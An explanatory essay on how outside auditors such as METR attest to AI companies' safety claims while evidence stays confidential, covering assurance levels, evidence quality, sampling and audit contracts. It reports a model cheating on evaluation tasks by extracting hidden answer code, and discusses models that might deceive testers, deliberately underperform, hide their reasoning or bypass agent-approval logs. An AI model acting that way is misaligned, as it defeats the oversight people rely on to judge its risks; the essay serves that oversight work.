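# How third-party auditors can vouch for AI safety claims while the evidence stays confidential

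## What it means to vouch for a claim without showing the evidence

In third-party attestation, an outside auditor examines a company's confidential evidence and tells the public whether the company's claim is true. AI companies have begun to use it for claims about safety. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026) with confidential passages cut. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version along with a good deal of other internal data, and in November it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for AI that speeds up AI research.

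A good part of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions is not public. In the companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that it could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The public therefore has to decide how much to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it. That depends on what METR checked, what standard it used and how thoroughly it looked, and accountants already have terms for all three.

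### Parties, claims and strengths of conclusion

When accountants check something other than past financial statements, such as a company's carbon emissions, they follow an international standard, ISAE 3000, whose text appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). It involves three main parties. The auditee (the standard's "responsible party") is the company responsible for what is being examined. The auditor ("practitioner") examines the evidence and signs a conclusion. The relying party ("intended user") acts on that conclusion without seeing the evidence, and may be a customer, an insurer, a regulator or any member of the public. The standard also defines separate roles for whoever measures the subject and whoever engages the auditor, but an AI company tends to fill both of these as well as being the auditee. For example, Anthropic built the models, assessed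 their risk and shared the material that METR read.

An attestation needs a claim and criteria, the written benchmarks for judging the claim. "Our model is safe" has no criteria, but "Our model has not crossed the threshold in our safety framework" does, because a safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a threshold is met. Under ISAE 3000, the criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and they must be available to the relying parties. An auditee can therefore keep its evidence confidential and still obtain a conclusion under the standard, but it must let the relying parties see the criteria.

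In an attestation, someone other than the auditor, usually the auditee, measures the subject against the criteria, and the auditor then concludes whether the result is free of material misstatement. If the auditor does the measuring, accountants call it a direct engagement. A misstatement is any difference between what the auditee reports and what correctly applying the criteria would give. Misstatements can be deliberate or accidental, and they include omissions.

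A misstatement is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence a decision that relying parties make based on the claim. Several small errors can be material together even if none is material alone. Materiality depends on what the relying parties need, so the same error can matter to one group and not to another. For example, METR's doubt about the early warning threshold changes little for someone who only wants to know whether Anthropic's July models were likely to cause a catastrophe, but it is probably material to a regulator who relies on that threshold to trigger precautions.

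The auditor can still pass a claim that is materially wrong, a risk accountants call "engagement risk". The two standard levels of assurance differ in how far the auditor reduces this risk. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces it to an acceptably low level and gives an outright opinion that the claim is fairly stated. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk, does less work, and reports only whether anything came up to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. The threshold for how big an error must be to matter is the same for both.

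An auditor who gives limited assurance must consider how the company prepared its claim. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must also understand the internal controls over that process and establish, by more than asking the staff responsible, that the company has put them in place. If the auditor's conclusion relies on those controls, the auditor must test that they work. Suppose an AI company claims that it would catch its own models misbehaving on internal systems. Limited assurance might mean studying how the company arrived at that claim and investigating where it seems most likely to be wrong. Reasonable assurance might mean planting some misbehaviour and checking whether an alarm goes off. Even under limited assurance, an auditor who comes across something suspicious must keep investigating until it can either dismiss the matter or conclude that the claim is materially wrong.

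Under ISAE 3000, an auditor giving either reasonable or limited assurance may accept records and documents as genuine unless it has reason to think otherwise, so neither conclusion means that the auditor searched for forgeries. Reviews of AI companies do not always fit these two categories. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the model Claude Opus 4.6, graded each of Anthropic's claims, with grades ranging from "agree" through "mostly agree" to "uncertain". A relying party cannot translate these grades directly into reasonable or limited assurance.

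### Why companies withhold the evidence

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gave two reasons for withholding some of the information relevant to its safety work. Some of it could be useful to malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is easier to accept, because a full description of how a safeguard works would also help people get around it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers already withhold details of scenarios in which a model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

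Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its Opus 4.6 report, labelling four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR read all five and thought that publishing them would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought that Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm.

By November the stated reason had changed. In a passage METR quotes, Anthropic described its redactions to METR's study of AI research as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is an argument about safety as well as business, since a technique that speeds up one company's research would also speed up research at companies that take fewer precautions. The same redactions also benefit Anthropic commercially by slowing its rivals, and a reader who cannot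 see the redacted text cannot tell which motive led to the redactions.

Some of the evidence concerns people. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and read governance records, and part of Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 relied on monitoring how people inside and outside the company used the model. Regardless of what this evidence revealed about the model, publishing it in full could expose what employees told an auditor in confidence or what users typed.

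If a company published all its evidence, specialists would benefit, but most other readers, such as insurers and legislators, would still have to rely on a specialist's reading of it. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had multiple plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it after close study.

If a developer publishes nothing, the public has only its word, and there are good reasons to discount it. The same company that wants to ship capable models quickly also decides whether they are too risky to ship, and Brundage and colleagues describe how this can put pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. Even without such pressure, people who work closely together stop noticing the assumptions they share. The market does not correct either problem. If outsiders cannot tell careful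 developers from careless ones, a careless developer can make the same safety claims while spending less, and a careful one gets no credit for the precautions it pays for.

Many outsiders test the products that a company sells. These tests miss models that the company uses only internally, and they can't show whether the company played down or hid its own unwelcome results. Brundage and colleagues expect such tests to miss more over time. As systems grow more complex, with several models working on one problem, the final output reveals less about how the system produced it, and a sufficiently capable model might deceive its testers or deliberately underperform.

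### Facts, judgements and what readers take on trust

Letting an auditor see the file and report back is a way to avoid both failures, but it covers some very different activities. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, drew two distinctions that help separate them in a post on the forum LessWrong.

An auditor can generate new facts or analyse evidence that others supply. An outside team that tries to break into a company's computer systems is generating facts about their security, while one that reads the company's risk report and asks whether the conclusion follows is analysing evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a clear case of analysis, because it relies solely on Anthropic's internal report. Shlegeris suspects that the two jobs call for different skills and sees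 little reason for one organisation to do both. He also expects that when the danger is greatest, companies will have to report most of the relevant facts themselves, with outsiders generating only a small share.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the most pressing need is for far more concrete evidence about whether humans could lose control of AI systems. Cotra says outside investigators should help produce it as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and finding ways to test them. This view differs from Shlegeris's partly because the two are describing different times. Cotra describes a young science with few settled methods, while Shlegeris describes a later period in which somebody has to weigh a great mass of company data. Under both views, a relying party benefits from knowing who generated the evidence, because an auditor who only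 analyses it inherits whatever errors the auditee put into it.

Shlegeris also distinguishes reports by whether their conclusions rely on facts they do not state. If they do, he calls this "evidence-laundering", because it turns private evidence into a publishable conclusion. He means the label neutrally and expects to replace it. The extreme case is a report that amounts to "based on private facts, things look ok". If a report states its facts openly, the reader only has to believe that the auditor is not lying, even if no reader can check those facts.

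The same document can contain both kinds of statement. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR reported that an automated scan of Anthropic's training environments had failed to run on 4% of them. Readers cannot confirm the figure, but they can decide for themselves whether it is worrying. Elsewhere in the review, METR withdrew an objection because Anthropic had privately explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. METR did not publish the explanation, so readers have to trust METR's judgement that it was a good one.

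Auditors have secrets of their own as well, such as test questions that they do not publish. Shlegeris therefore records separately whose unstated facts a conclusion depends on. Some of his classifications:

| Assessment | Kind of work | Relies on the company's unstated facts | Relies on the auditor's unstated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests by METR and the UK AI Security Institute | Generates facts | No | Yes |
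| Security penetration testing | Generates facts | Yes | No |
| The US government's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek | Generates facts | No | No |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report | Analyses evidence | Yes | No |
| Redwood's review of how OpenAI trained its models' written reasoning | Analyses evidence | No | No |

Cotra wants as few conclusions as possible to rest on undisclosed facts. She accepts that scientists outside METR will generally have to trust that it is not lying, but thinks they should not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Her best argument is that published evidence lets people evaluate the evaluators. If auditors publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a thorough investigation from a lazy one, and a company can get away with hiring an auditor that is too friendly. She adds that rival companies learn about each other's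 safety methods mainly from public information, so a verdict alone gives them nothing to copy. She grants that full openness is not possible, and that METR withheld its own prompts and code in one investigation. Her argument is a strong case for disclosing every fact that can safely be disclosed, but outsiders will still have to trust the auditors' judgement where the decisive facts would help an attacker.

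### Frontier AI auditing and who does it

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as work by a rigorous third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditor verifies specific claims a developer makes about safety and security, such as a figure for the computing power used in training, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. In accountants' terms, the verification resembles an attestation and the evaluation is closer to a direct engagement. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available, and Brundage and colleagues concentrate on those whose developers do not release the underlying model for download.

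The definition covers the whole company because risk can come from an unreleased model, weak information security or the way managers make decisions. An auditor who tests only one product may assess that product correctly but misjudge the overall risk. The proposal also includes four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much an audit relies on the company's word. Only at the top level could an auditor rule out materially significant deception. An earlier version of the idea appears in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, which recommended third-party auditing as one of several ways for developers to make claims that outsiders could verify.

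Cotra doubts that the verifying half can do much yet, because companies' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute cleanly. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026, according to Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), amid questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access close to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and had signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have also tested models before release and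 found problems that developers then fixed.

METR has the longest public record of the private groups. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its page *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though it accepts model access and free usage from companies. The same page lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download, so METR had the developer's cooperation for every closed model on the list.

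## Stating the claim and deciding how much evidence it needs

Before gathering evidence, an auditor has to agree with the auditee on exactly what the claim is and work out how sure the relying parties need to be that it is true. Agreeing on the claim can be difficult because, as Cotra argues, many companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify.

### Making a claim testable

An AI company might say that it has strong safeguards against misbehaving AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on its own computers. No evidence could show this to be wrong, because the company hasn't specified which safeguards it means or what it would count as weak. Suppose it has in mind a rule that an employee must approve anything an agent does on a security-critical system. The company can turn this into a testable claim by settling six points:

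| Point to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Subject | The rule that an employee approves agents' actions on security-critical systems |
| Criteria | An employee responsible for the system approved the action before it ran |
| Date | 1 July to 30 September 2026 |
| Scope | Every agent working inside the company, including unreleased models |
| Threshold | Fewer than 5% of actions lacked approval |
| What would falsify it | Evidence that 5% or more of the actions ran without approval |

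An auditor could now find the claim false, and a relying party can object to any of its terms. An insurer, for example, might consider 5% far too lenient, since one unapproved action by an agent could do serious damage.

The criteria should include rules for counting results. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The time horizon came out at about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it threw out the cheating attempts. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. A claim that the model's time horizon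 is under 24 hours would be true only if cheating counted as failure.

Vague scope can weaken a claim that otherwise looks precise. Anthropic claimed in 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected that Anthropic had not said how complex a task had to be, and suggested defining complexity by task length. The scope mattered because Anthropic used the claim to argue that its tests would have exposed bad motives. METR thought that recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a bad goal, might be simple enough for the model to do without visible reasoning.

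The date matters because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met. The assessment window for METR's Frontier Risk Report ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

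Published safety frameworks contain sentences that nobody could test. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, pick out one from Anthropic's 2025 framework, which said that the company "may also solicit external expert input prior to making final decisions" on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would comply with this sentence whether it consulted ten experts or none. Homewood and colleagues suggest replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments that state what triggers a consultation. With invented figures, the sentence might become:

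> From 1 January 2027, if a model reaches at least 80% of the score that would cross a capability threshold, we will get written comments on our capability and safeguards assessments from two experts with no financial ties to us before we decide to deploy it inside or outside the company.

An auditor could show that the company had broken this commitment by finding a single deployment decision without two sets of comments dated before it. The rewritten commitment doesn't guarantee good advice, because the company could still choose experts who tend to agree with it, but an auditor can at least check whether the consultation took place.

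Google DeepMind wrote that it expected its security measures "to evolve substantially". Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company specify which sources it will learn from, how it will choose new measures and who will be responsible for implementing them. OpenAI's original framework described its risk thresholds as "speculative" and subject to refinement, so an auditor would first have to establish which version of a threshold was in force on the date in question.

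### Choosing what to examine

The approval rule is a single safeguard. An auditor could instead examine what a model can do, whether the company follows its safety framework, or how the whole organisation manages risk.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that companies usually start by testing whether a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities. If it has, they add safeguards and assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Claims about capabilities are often negative, for example that a model can't meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Negative claims are hard to establish because a model that fails a test might have passed with a better prompt or better tools. The test may also measure the wrong thing, such as general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon.

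A safeguard's strength depends on who attacks it. An auditor can check the company's tests of the safeguard or try to break through with its own methods. If the auditor tries for three weeks and fails, it has some evidence that the safeguard can withstand attackers with similar skill and time, but a more determined attacker might still succeed.

Compliance with a framework is easier to judge because much of the evidence is records and interviews, and the auditor doesn't have to resolve open scientific questions. But a company can comply perfectly with a weak framework. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to control the risk.

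Brundage and colleagues, who want audits to cover the whole organisation, describe four ways in which a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest:

- The auditor tests the public product while the company uses a riskier version internally.
- The auditor tests one configuration, and the company later adds a tool or relaxes a filter.
- Each part behaves safely alone, but the parts are dangerous in combination. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of a system that chains many steps together.
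- The company protects its public service well but stores the model itself carelessly, so a thief could take the model and run it without any safeguards.

To avoid these errors, an auditor would have to examine the company's models and systems, computing hardware and decision-making. This is expensive, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that combining these findings into an overall assessment still needs research. For now, I would trust a narrow claim with a list of what it excludes more than a broad claim that a company is safe.

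### Reviewing compliance with a safety framework

By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning reviews of whether they followed their own frameworks. Homewood and colleagues describe three methods for such a review.

The approach that takes the least work is to grade each commitment as written, for example as "compliant", "partially compliant" or "noncompliant". Readers can easily match the grades to the published framework. But if a commitment is vague, the grade depends heavily on how the auditor reads it, and the company learns little about what to fix.

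Alternatively, the company can translate its commitments into controls, meaning specific policies, processes or technical measures. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a commitment to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. A safety case is a structured argument that the model is safe. The controls might include assigning two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The auditor then tests a random sample of the controls. Staff know what they have to do, and each failure points to something the company can fix. But somebody has to write the controls, perhaps a professional firm at considerable cost, and rigid controls can slow a company's response to new risks. The controls are also only a proxy for the commitment, since a company could hold every meeting and still have an inaccurate safety case.

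The third method grades how well developed each process is, usually on a five-level scale. If a company commits to forecasting when models will reach dangerous capabilities, for example, level 1 means it makes few or no forecasts, level 3 means it makes them consistently and uses them in management decisions, and level 5 means it consistently performs as well as the best human forecasters. Companies often aim for level 3. This method suits complex processes and encourages steady improvement, but it is expensive to set up and maintain. Homewood and colleagues think it probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, because compliance only requires defining one acceptable level.

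They also sketch reviews of different depths. In the minimalist version, a large accounting firm grades the framework as written, using high-level sources such as organisation charts and board minutes. The company schedules the review when it likes and doesn't commit to delaying anything if it fails. In the comprehensive version, the accountants work with technical experts every year, test a detailed set of controls, interview staff and examine the models and system logs. The company delays certain releases or other actions until it complies in key areas.

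Homewood and colleagues consider the minimalist version a realistic first step for a leading AI company, but it would give outsiders very little assurance. Organisation charts show how a company intends to govern itself but not what its staff do, and a company that chooses the review date can wait until it expects a good result.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) as follows. The last column gives their forecasts from January 2026.

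| Level | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Can it rule out deception? | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months of sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs, plus some internal documents | Most of what the company states | No | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months of partial access to the model's internals, safety cases, decision records and staff | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving it | No, but it can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results | Early to mid-2026 |
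| AAL-3 | Years of full access to all models, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most of it, but not the most sophisticated | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous access, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks | Yes, if the deception is materially significant | Possibly late 2027 |

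At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of work turned up no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could easily miss an ability that takes great skill to bring out, or a model that the company never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues call this level "limited assurance", but they note that such work would not qualify as an audit under some other fields' standards. It also does not necessarily meet the accountants' standard for limited assurance.

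An auditor at AAL-2 bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It reruns a sample of the company's tests, checks that the model it examined is the one customers use, and compares what staff do with what the policies require. It could still miss problems in anything it didn't sample.

AAL-3 adds compute accounting, which tracks how the company uses its computing power so that a large secret training run would show up as a gap. AAL-4 is for cases where even a well-funded cheat must not succeed, such as checking that the United States and China are keeping an AI safety agreement. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

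Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. METR's access at Anthropic in 2026, which included unredacted reports and other internal data, resembles AAL-2 more than AAL-1, although access alone does not show that an auditor did all the work AAL-2 requires. In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and their dates for both assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Relying parties should therefore assume for now that a determined company could deceive its auditor.

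### Ranking the evidence

In *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, ranks four ways to test whether a control works. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and redoing the control independently. Asking is never enough by itself. Homewood and colleagues point out that staff at an AI company may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or stand to gain financially from a release.

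Watching a process ranks below reading documents. PCAOB's *AS 1105* cautions that the auditor sees only what happens at that moment, and that people may act differently when someone is watching. Documents can cover a much longer period, but they can record a review that wasn't done properly. In CAQ (2019), the Center for Audit Quality, a US body for the auditing profession, warns that checking that somebody signed off on a review provides little or no evidence that the review is effective. If an employee approved 400 agent actions in an hour, the log would look complete even though nobody had seriously considered the requests.

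The PCAOB's ranking leaves out confirmation, in which the auditor gets information directly from an outside party. Under AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone, so confirmation is often stronger than the company's own documents. A US rule in the Federal Register (2023) requires auditors to confirm cash with the third party that holds it, or to get equally reliable evidence directly from a knowledgeable outside source. Auditors may not rely solely on requests that ask for a reply only if something is wrong, because the recipient may not have read the request.

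For the approval rule, the five procedures might look like this:

| Procedure, weakest first | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Asks staff whether they approve every action | Staff may not know, or may not say |
| Watching | Sits with an employee as requests come in | Covers one occasion, and people may take more care |
| Reading documents | Inspects the approval log | An approval doesn't show that anyone considered the request |
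| Confirming with others | Asks the cloud provider for its own record of access | The provider may see only part of what happened |
| Redoing the work | Reviews past requests afresh and compares decisions | Repeats any flaw in the rule itself |

When a claim concerns a model's abilities, redoing the work means rerunning the company's tests. The Frontier Model Forum reports that auditors usually focus on surprising results and those close to a threshold. Reruns can expose coding errors or show that a small change in wording alters the score. The results are unlikely to match exactly, because models can answer the same question differently each time. Rerunning a badly designed test also repeats its flaws.

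### METR's assurance checklist

An auditor's conclusion sometimes relies on facts the auditor can't check. METR faced this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. METR could test the model and read its written reasoning, but the test results and the reasoning could both be misleading if, for example, OpenAI had trained the model to hide its abilities. METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions behind its conclusions, and OpenAI responded. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR's Lucas Sato later said that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language from its public report, and that none of the redactions affected its conclusions.

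METR did publish the similar checklist that it gave Anthropic later that year. It asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability.
- It had not penalised the model for writing down reasoning about deception or other misbehaviour.
- Its monitoring had never caught the model deliberately underperforming during training.
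- It had shared with METR any special tools or techniques needed to bring out the model's abilities.

This still relies on asking the company, which yields the weakest kind of evidence. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it published a table pairing its key assumptions with OpenAI's assurances, and said it was assuming they were true without having independently verified them. Several items on the Anthropic checklist also cover only what the company knows, so a company that had never looked for a problem could honestly confirm that it knew of none.

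Even so, a company finds it harder to mislead by omission when answering precise written questions than in a general conversation, and the questions can prompt it to recheck its claims. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. METR also asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers, which gave people with direct knowledge a chance to spot mistakes.

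METR then tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview can't rule out much, but the method is sound, because a company would find it hard to coordinate a false story among employees who don't know what it told the auditor. METR was still using written assurances in June 2026, when OpenAI updated its answers to a later questionnaire for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation.

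### Calculating how much risk the auditor can accept

Accountants use a simple formula to decide how thorough their own tests must be:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that a material error exists and gets past the auditor. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's controls then fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* describes the product of inherent and control risk as the risk of material misstatement. PCAOB's *AS 1101* explains that the higher this risk is, the lower detection risk has to be.

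Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the company's claim about agent approvals would contain a material error without any controls, and a 50% chance that the controls would miss it. Then:

0.05 = 0.8 × 0.5 × detection risk

detection risk = 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125

The auditor can therefore accept at most a 12.5% chance of missing such an error. The PCAOB allows an auditor to set control risk below the maximum only with evidence from testing the controls. If this auditor hasn't tested them, it must set control risk at 1, and the permitted detection risk halves to 6.25%.

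When audit risk is 5%, the chance that a clean opinion is wrong can be higher than 5%. In the first example, there is a 60% chance that no material error is left for the auditor to find, and a 5% chance that one is left and the auditor misses it. If the auditor never raises false alarms, it will give a clean opinion 65% of the time, and 5 out of every 65 clean opinions, or about 8%, will be wrong.

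The arithmetic is only as accurate as the estimates, and AI auditors have few past cases to base them on. Deception makes the estimates less reliable, because managers who want to hide an error may be able to override the controls and steer the auditor away from it. An auditor that suspects this should estimate its chance of missing an error that somebody is hiding, which may be much higher than its chance of missing an honest mistake.

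### How many records to check

When a claim covers many similar records, the auditor can calculate how many to check. If 5% of the agents' actions lacked approval, each randomly chosen record would have a 95% chance of being clean, and the chance that all *n* records in a sample were clean would be 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at 59 records. So if an auditor checks 59 random records and finds no breach, it can be 95% confident that the breach rate is under 5%. To be equally confident that the rate is under 1%, it needs 299 clean records. The number of clean records needed for 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the breach rate the auditor wants to rule out.

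The auditor would need 41 clean records if the permitted detection risk were 12.5%, as in the earlier example, and 55 if it were 6.25%. These numbers apply only if the auditor finds no breaches. An auditor who wants to allow for one breach and still be 95% confident that the rate is under 5% should plan to check 93 records from the start.

The Australian standard-setter AUASB warns that sampling can lead an auditor to conclude that controls work better or worse than they do. For example, if a company claims a breach rate under 5% and the true rate is 1%, the claim is correct, but a random sample of 59 still has a 45% chance of containing at least one breach.

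Sampling is also poorly suited to rare disasters. If agents took 20,000 actions during the quarter, a sample of 299 clean records would still be consistent with almost 200 unapproved actions. Where a single unapproved action could be catastrophic, the auditor should check every record, which may be practical if software can do the checking. Random samples are also a problem in tests of safeguards, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. A filter that blocks 99% of a random set of harmful requests offers little protection against someone who has found a request that gets through and keeps using it.

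All these calculations fail if the company chooses the records. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 actions, or 10%, lacked approval. A random sample of 59 would miss all of them only 0.2% of the time, but a company that picks the sample can leave them out every time. Under AS 1105, an auditor can't project results from specifically selected items to the whole set.

Choosing at random from the company's list doesn't solve the problem if the list is incomplete. If the company leaves out 1,800 of the 2,000 breaches, a random sample of 59 from the remaining records will contain no breaches about 52% of the time. If it leaves out all 2,000, the auditor could read every record on the list and find nothing wrong. Breaches can be missing from the list without any dishonesty, since an agent that bypasses the approval system may leave no record there.

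AS 1105 requires auditors to test whether information from the company is complete, or to test the controls that keep it complete. For the approval rule, the auditor could start with the access logs of the security-critical systems and look for an approval to match each action. Starting with the approvals would miss any action for which nobody had asked permission. If the same people could alter both sets of records, the auditor would need a third source, such as the cloud provider's logs. If the auditor cannot establish that the records are complete, it should limit its conclusion to the records it received.

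## Giving auditors access without leaking secrets

An auditor can compare access logs with approval records only if the company lets it see both, and the company will hesitate unless it trusts the auditor to keep what it learns confidential. The two sides agree on access and confidentiality in a contract. Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies typically write a new contract for each assessor, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that the company can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. They add that companies in other industries routinely show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and testing laboratories.

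### What the contract should settle

The contract should define what the auditor may see, preferably by listing what the company may withhold rather than what it must hand over. The auditor is then entitled to everything not on the list, including records it wouldn't have known to ask for.

The audit contract needs a separate clause on copying. An auditor that reads documents on the company's premises and takes nothing away can't leak much, but it also can't recheck a figure later, and nobody can review how it reached its conclusion. One compromise is for the auditor to keep its notes and a list of every document it read, while the company promises to preserve the documents.

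Before publication, the company should have a chance to correct factual errors but no power over the conclusions. Some contracts have given the company much more power. Anthropic could veto the October review of its risk report by Jurkovic and colleagues and redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Even an unused veto makes a company's record harder to interpret, because readers see only the reviews that the company allowed, and a company that vetoed every bad result would still have an excellent published record.

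A company without a veto can still weaken a bad result by redacting the evidence for it. Suppose a new training method makes a model cheaper to run but its written reasoning harder to follow. The method is a trade secret, but it is also a reason to doubt any monitoring that relies on reading the model's reasoning. The contract should therefore list the kinds of information the company may redact and specify who decides whether a passage qualifies. A company that decides alone can stretch a category to cover something embarrassing, while an auditor that decides alone may publish a trade secret by mistake. A neutral expert could settle disputes, but one more person would then know the secret.

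Readers also need to know when something is missing. In the pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this was a subjective call. Readers were not told about some omitted details that supported its key claims. In November's assessment of Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without giving away the secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the full report should still go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

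Without a deadline, a company can delay a report until it is no longer useful. In its pilot, METR sent companies a draft one week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to ask for approval. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. A week is enough to catch factual errors, but it may be too short to settle a dispute over dozens of redactions.

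The pilot also shows why a contract should cover withdrawal. Any company could leave silently at any point before it had approved the release of its non-public information. Four companies appear in the published report, and a reader can't tell whether a fifth joined and left after seeing its private results. METR offered this option partly to maintain good relations with the companies, and it says plainly that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. With invented figures, a stricter contract might say:

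> The company may request redactions within 10 working days of receiving the draft, naming the passage and the permitted category each time. The auditor may publish after 15 working days. It may say that it removed material, describe the general subject of that material, and state whether the audit's conclusions depend on it. If either side ends the engagement early, the auditor may publish the date and say who ended it.

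Under the last sentence, a company could still withdraw, but its withdrawal would be visible. The same rule should apply to the auditor, because quietly dropping a difficult case also leaves the public with a misleading record.

Even with a good contract, auditors can still feel some pressure from the companies they audit. The companies had no right to approve the pilot report, but METR still set a relatively high bar for contesting the redactions they requested. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

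### Forms of access

The contract must also specify how the auditor gets to the evidence. The main options expose different kinds of information:

| Form of access | What it can reveal | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Documents sent to the auditor | The company's full argument and test results | Entire files, if someone breaks into the auditor's systems |
| Reading room at the company | Material too sensitive to send out | Whatever the reader notes down or remembers |
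| Staff interviews | How people work in practice, and where they disagree | Who spoke candidly, and stray remarks about other projects |
| Model access | What an unreleased model can do | Login credentials, the model's outputs and its abilities |
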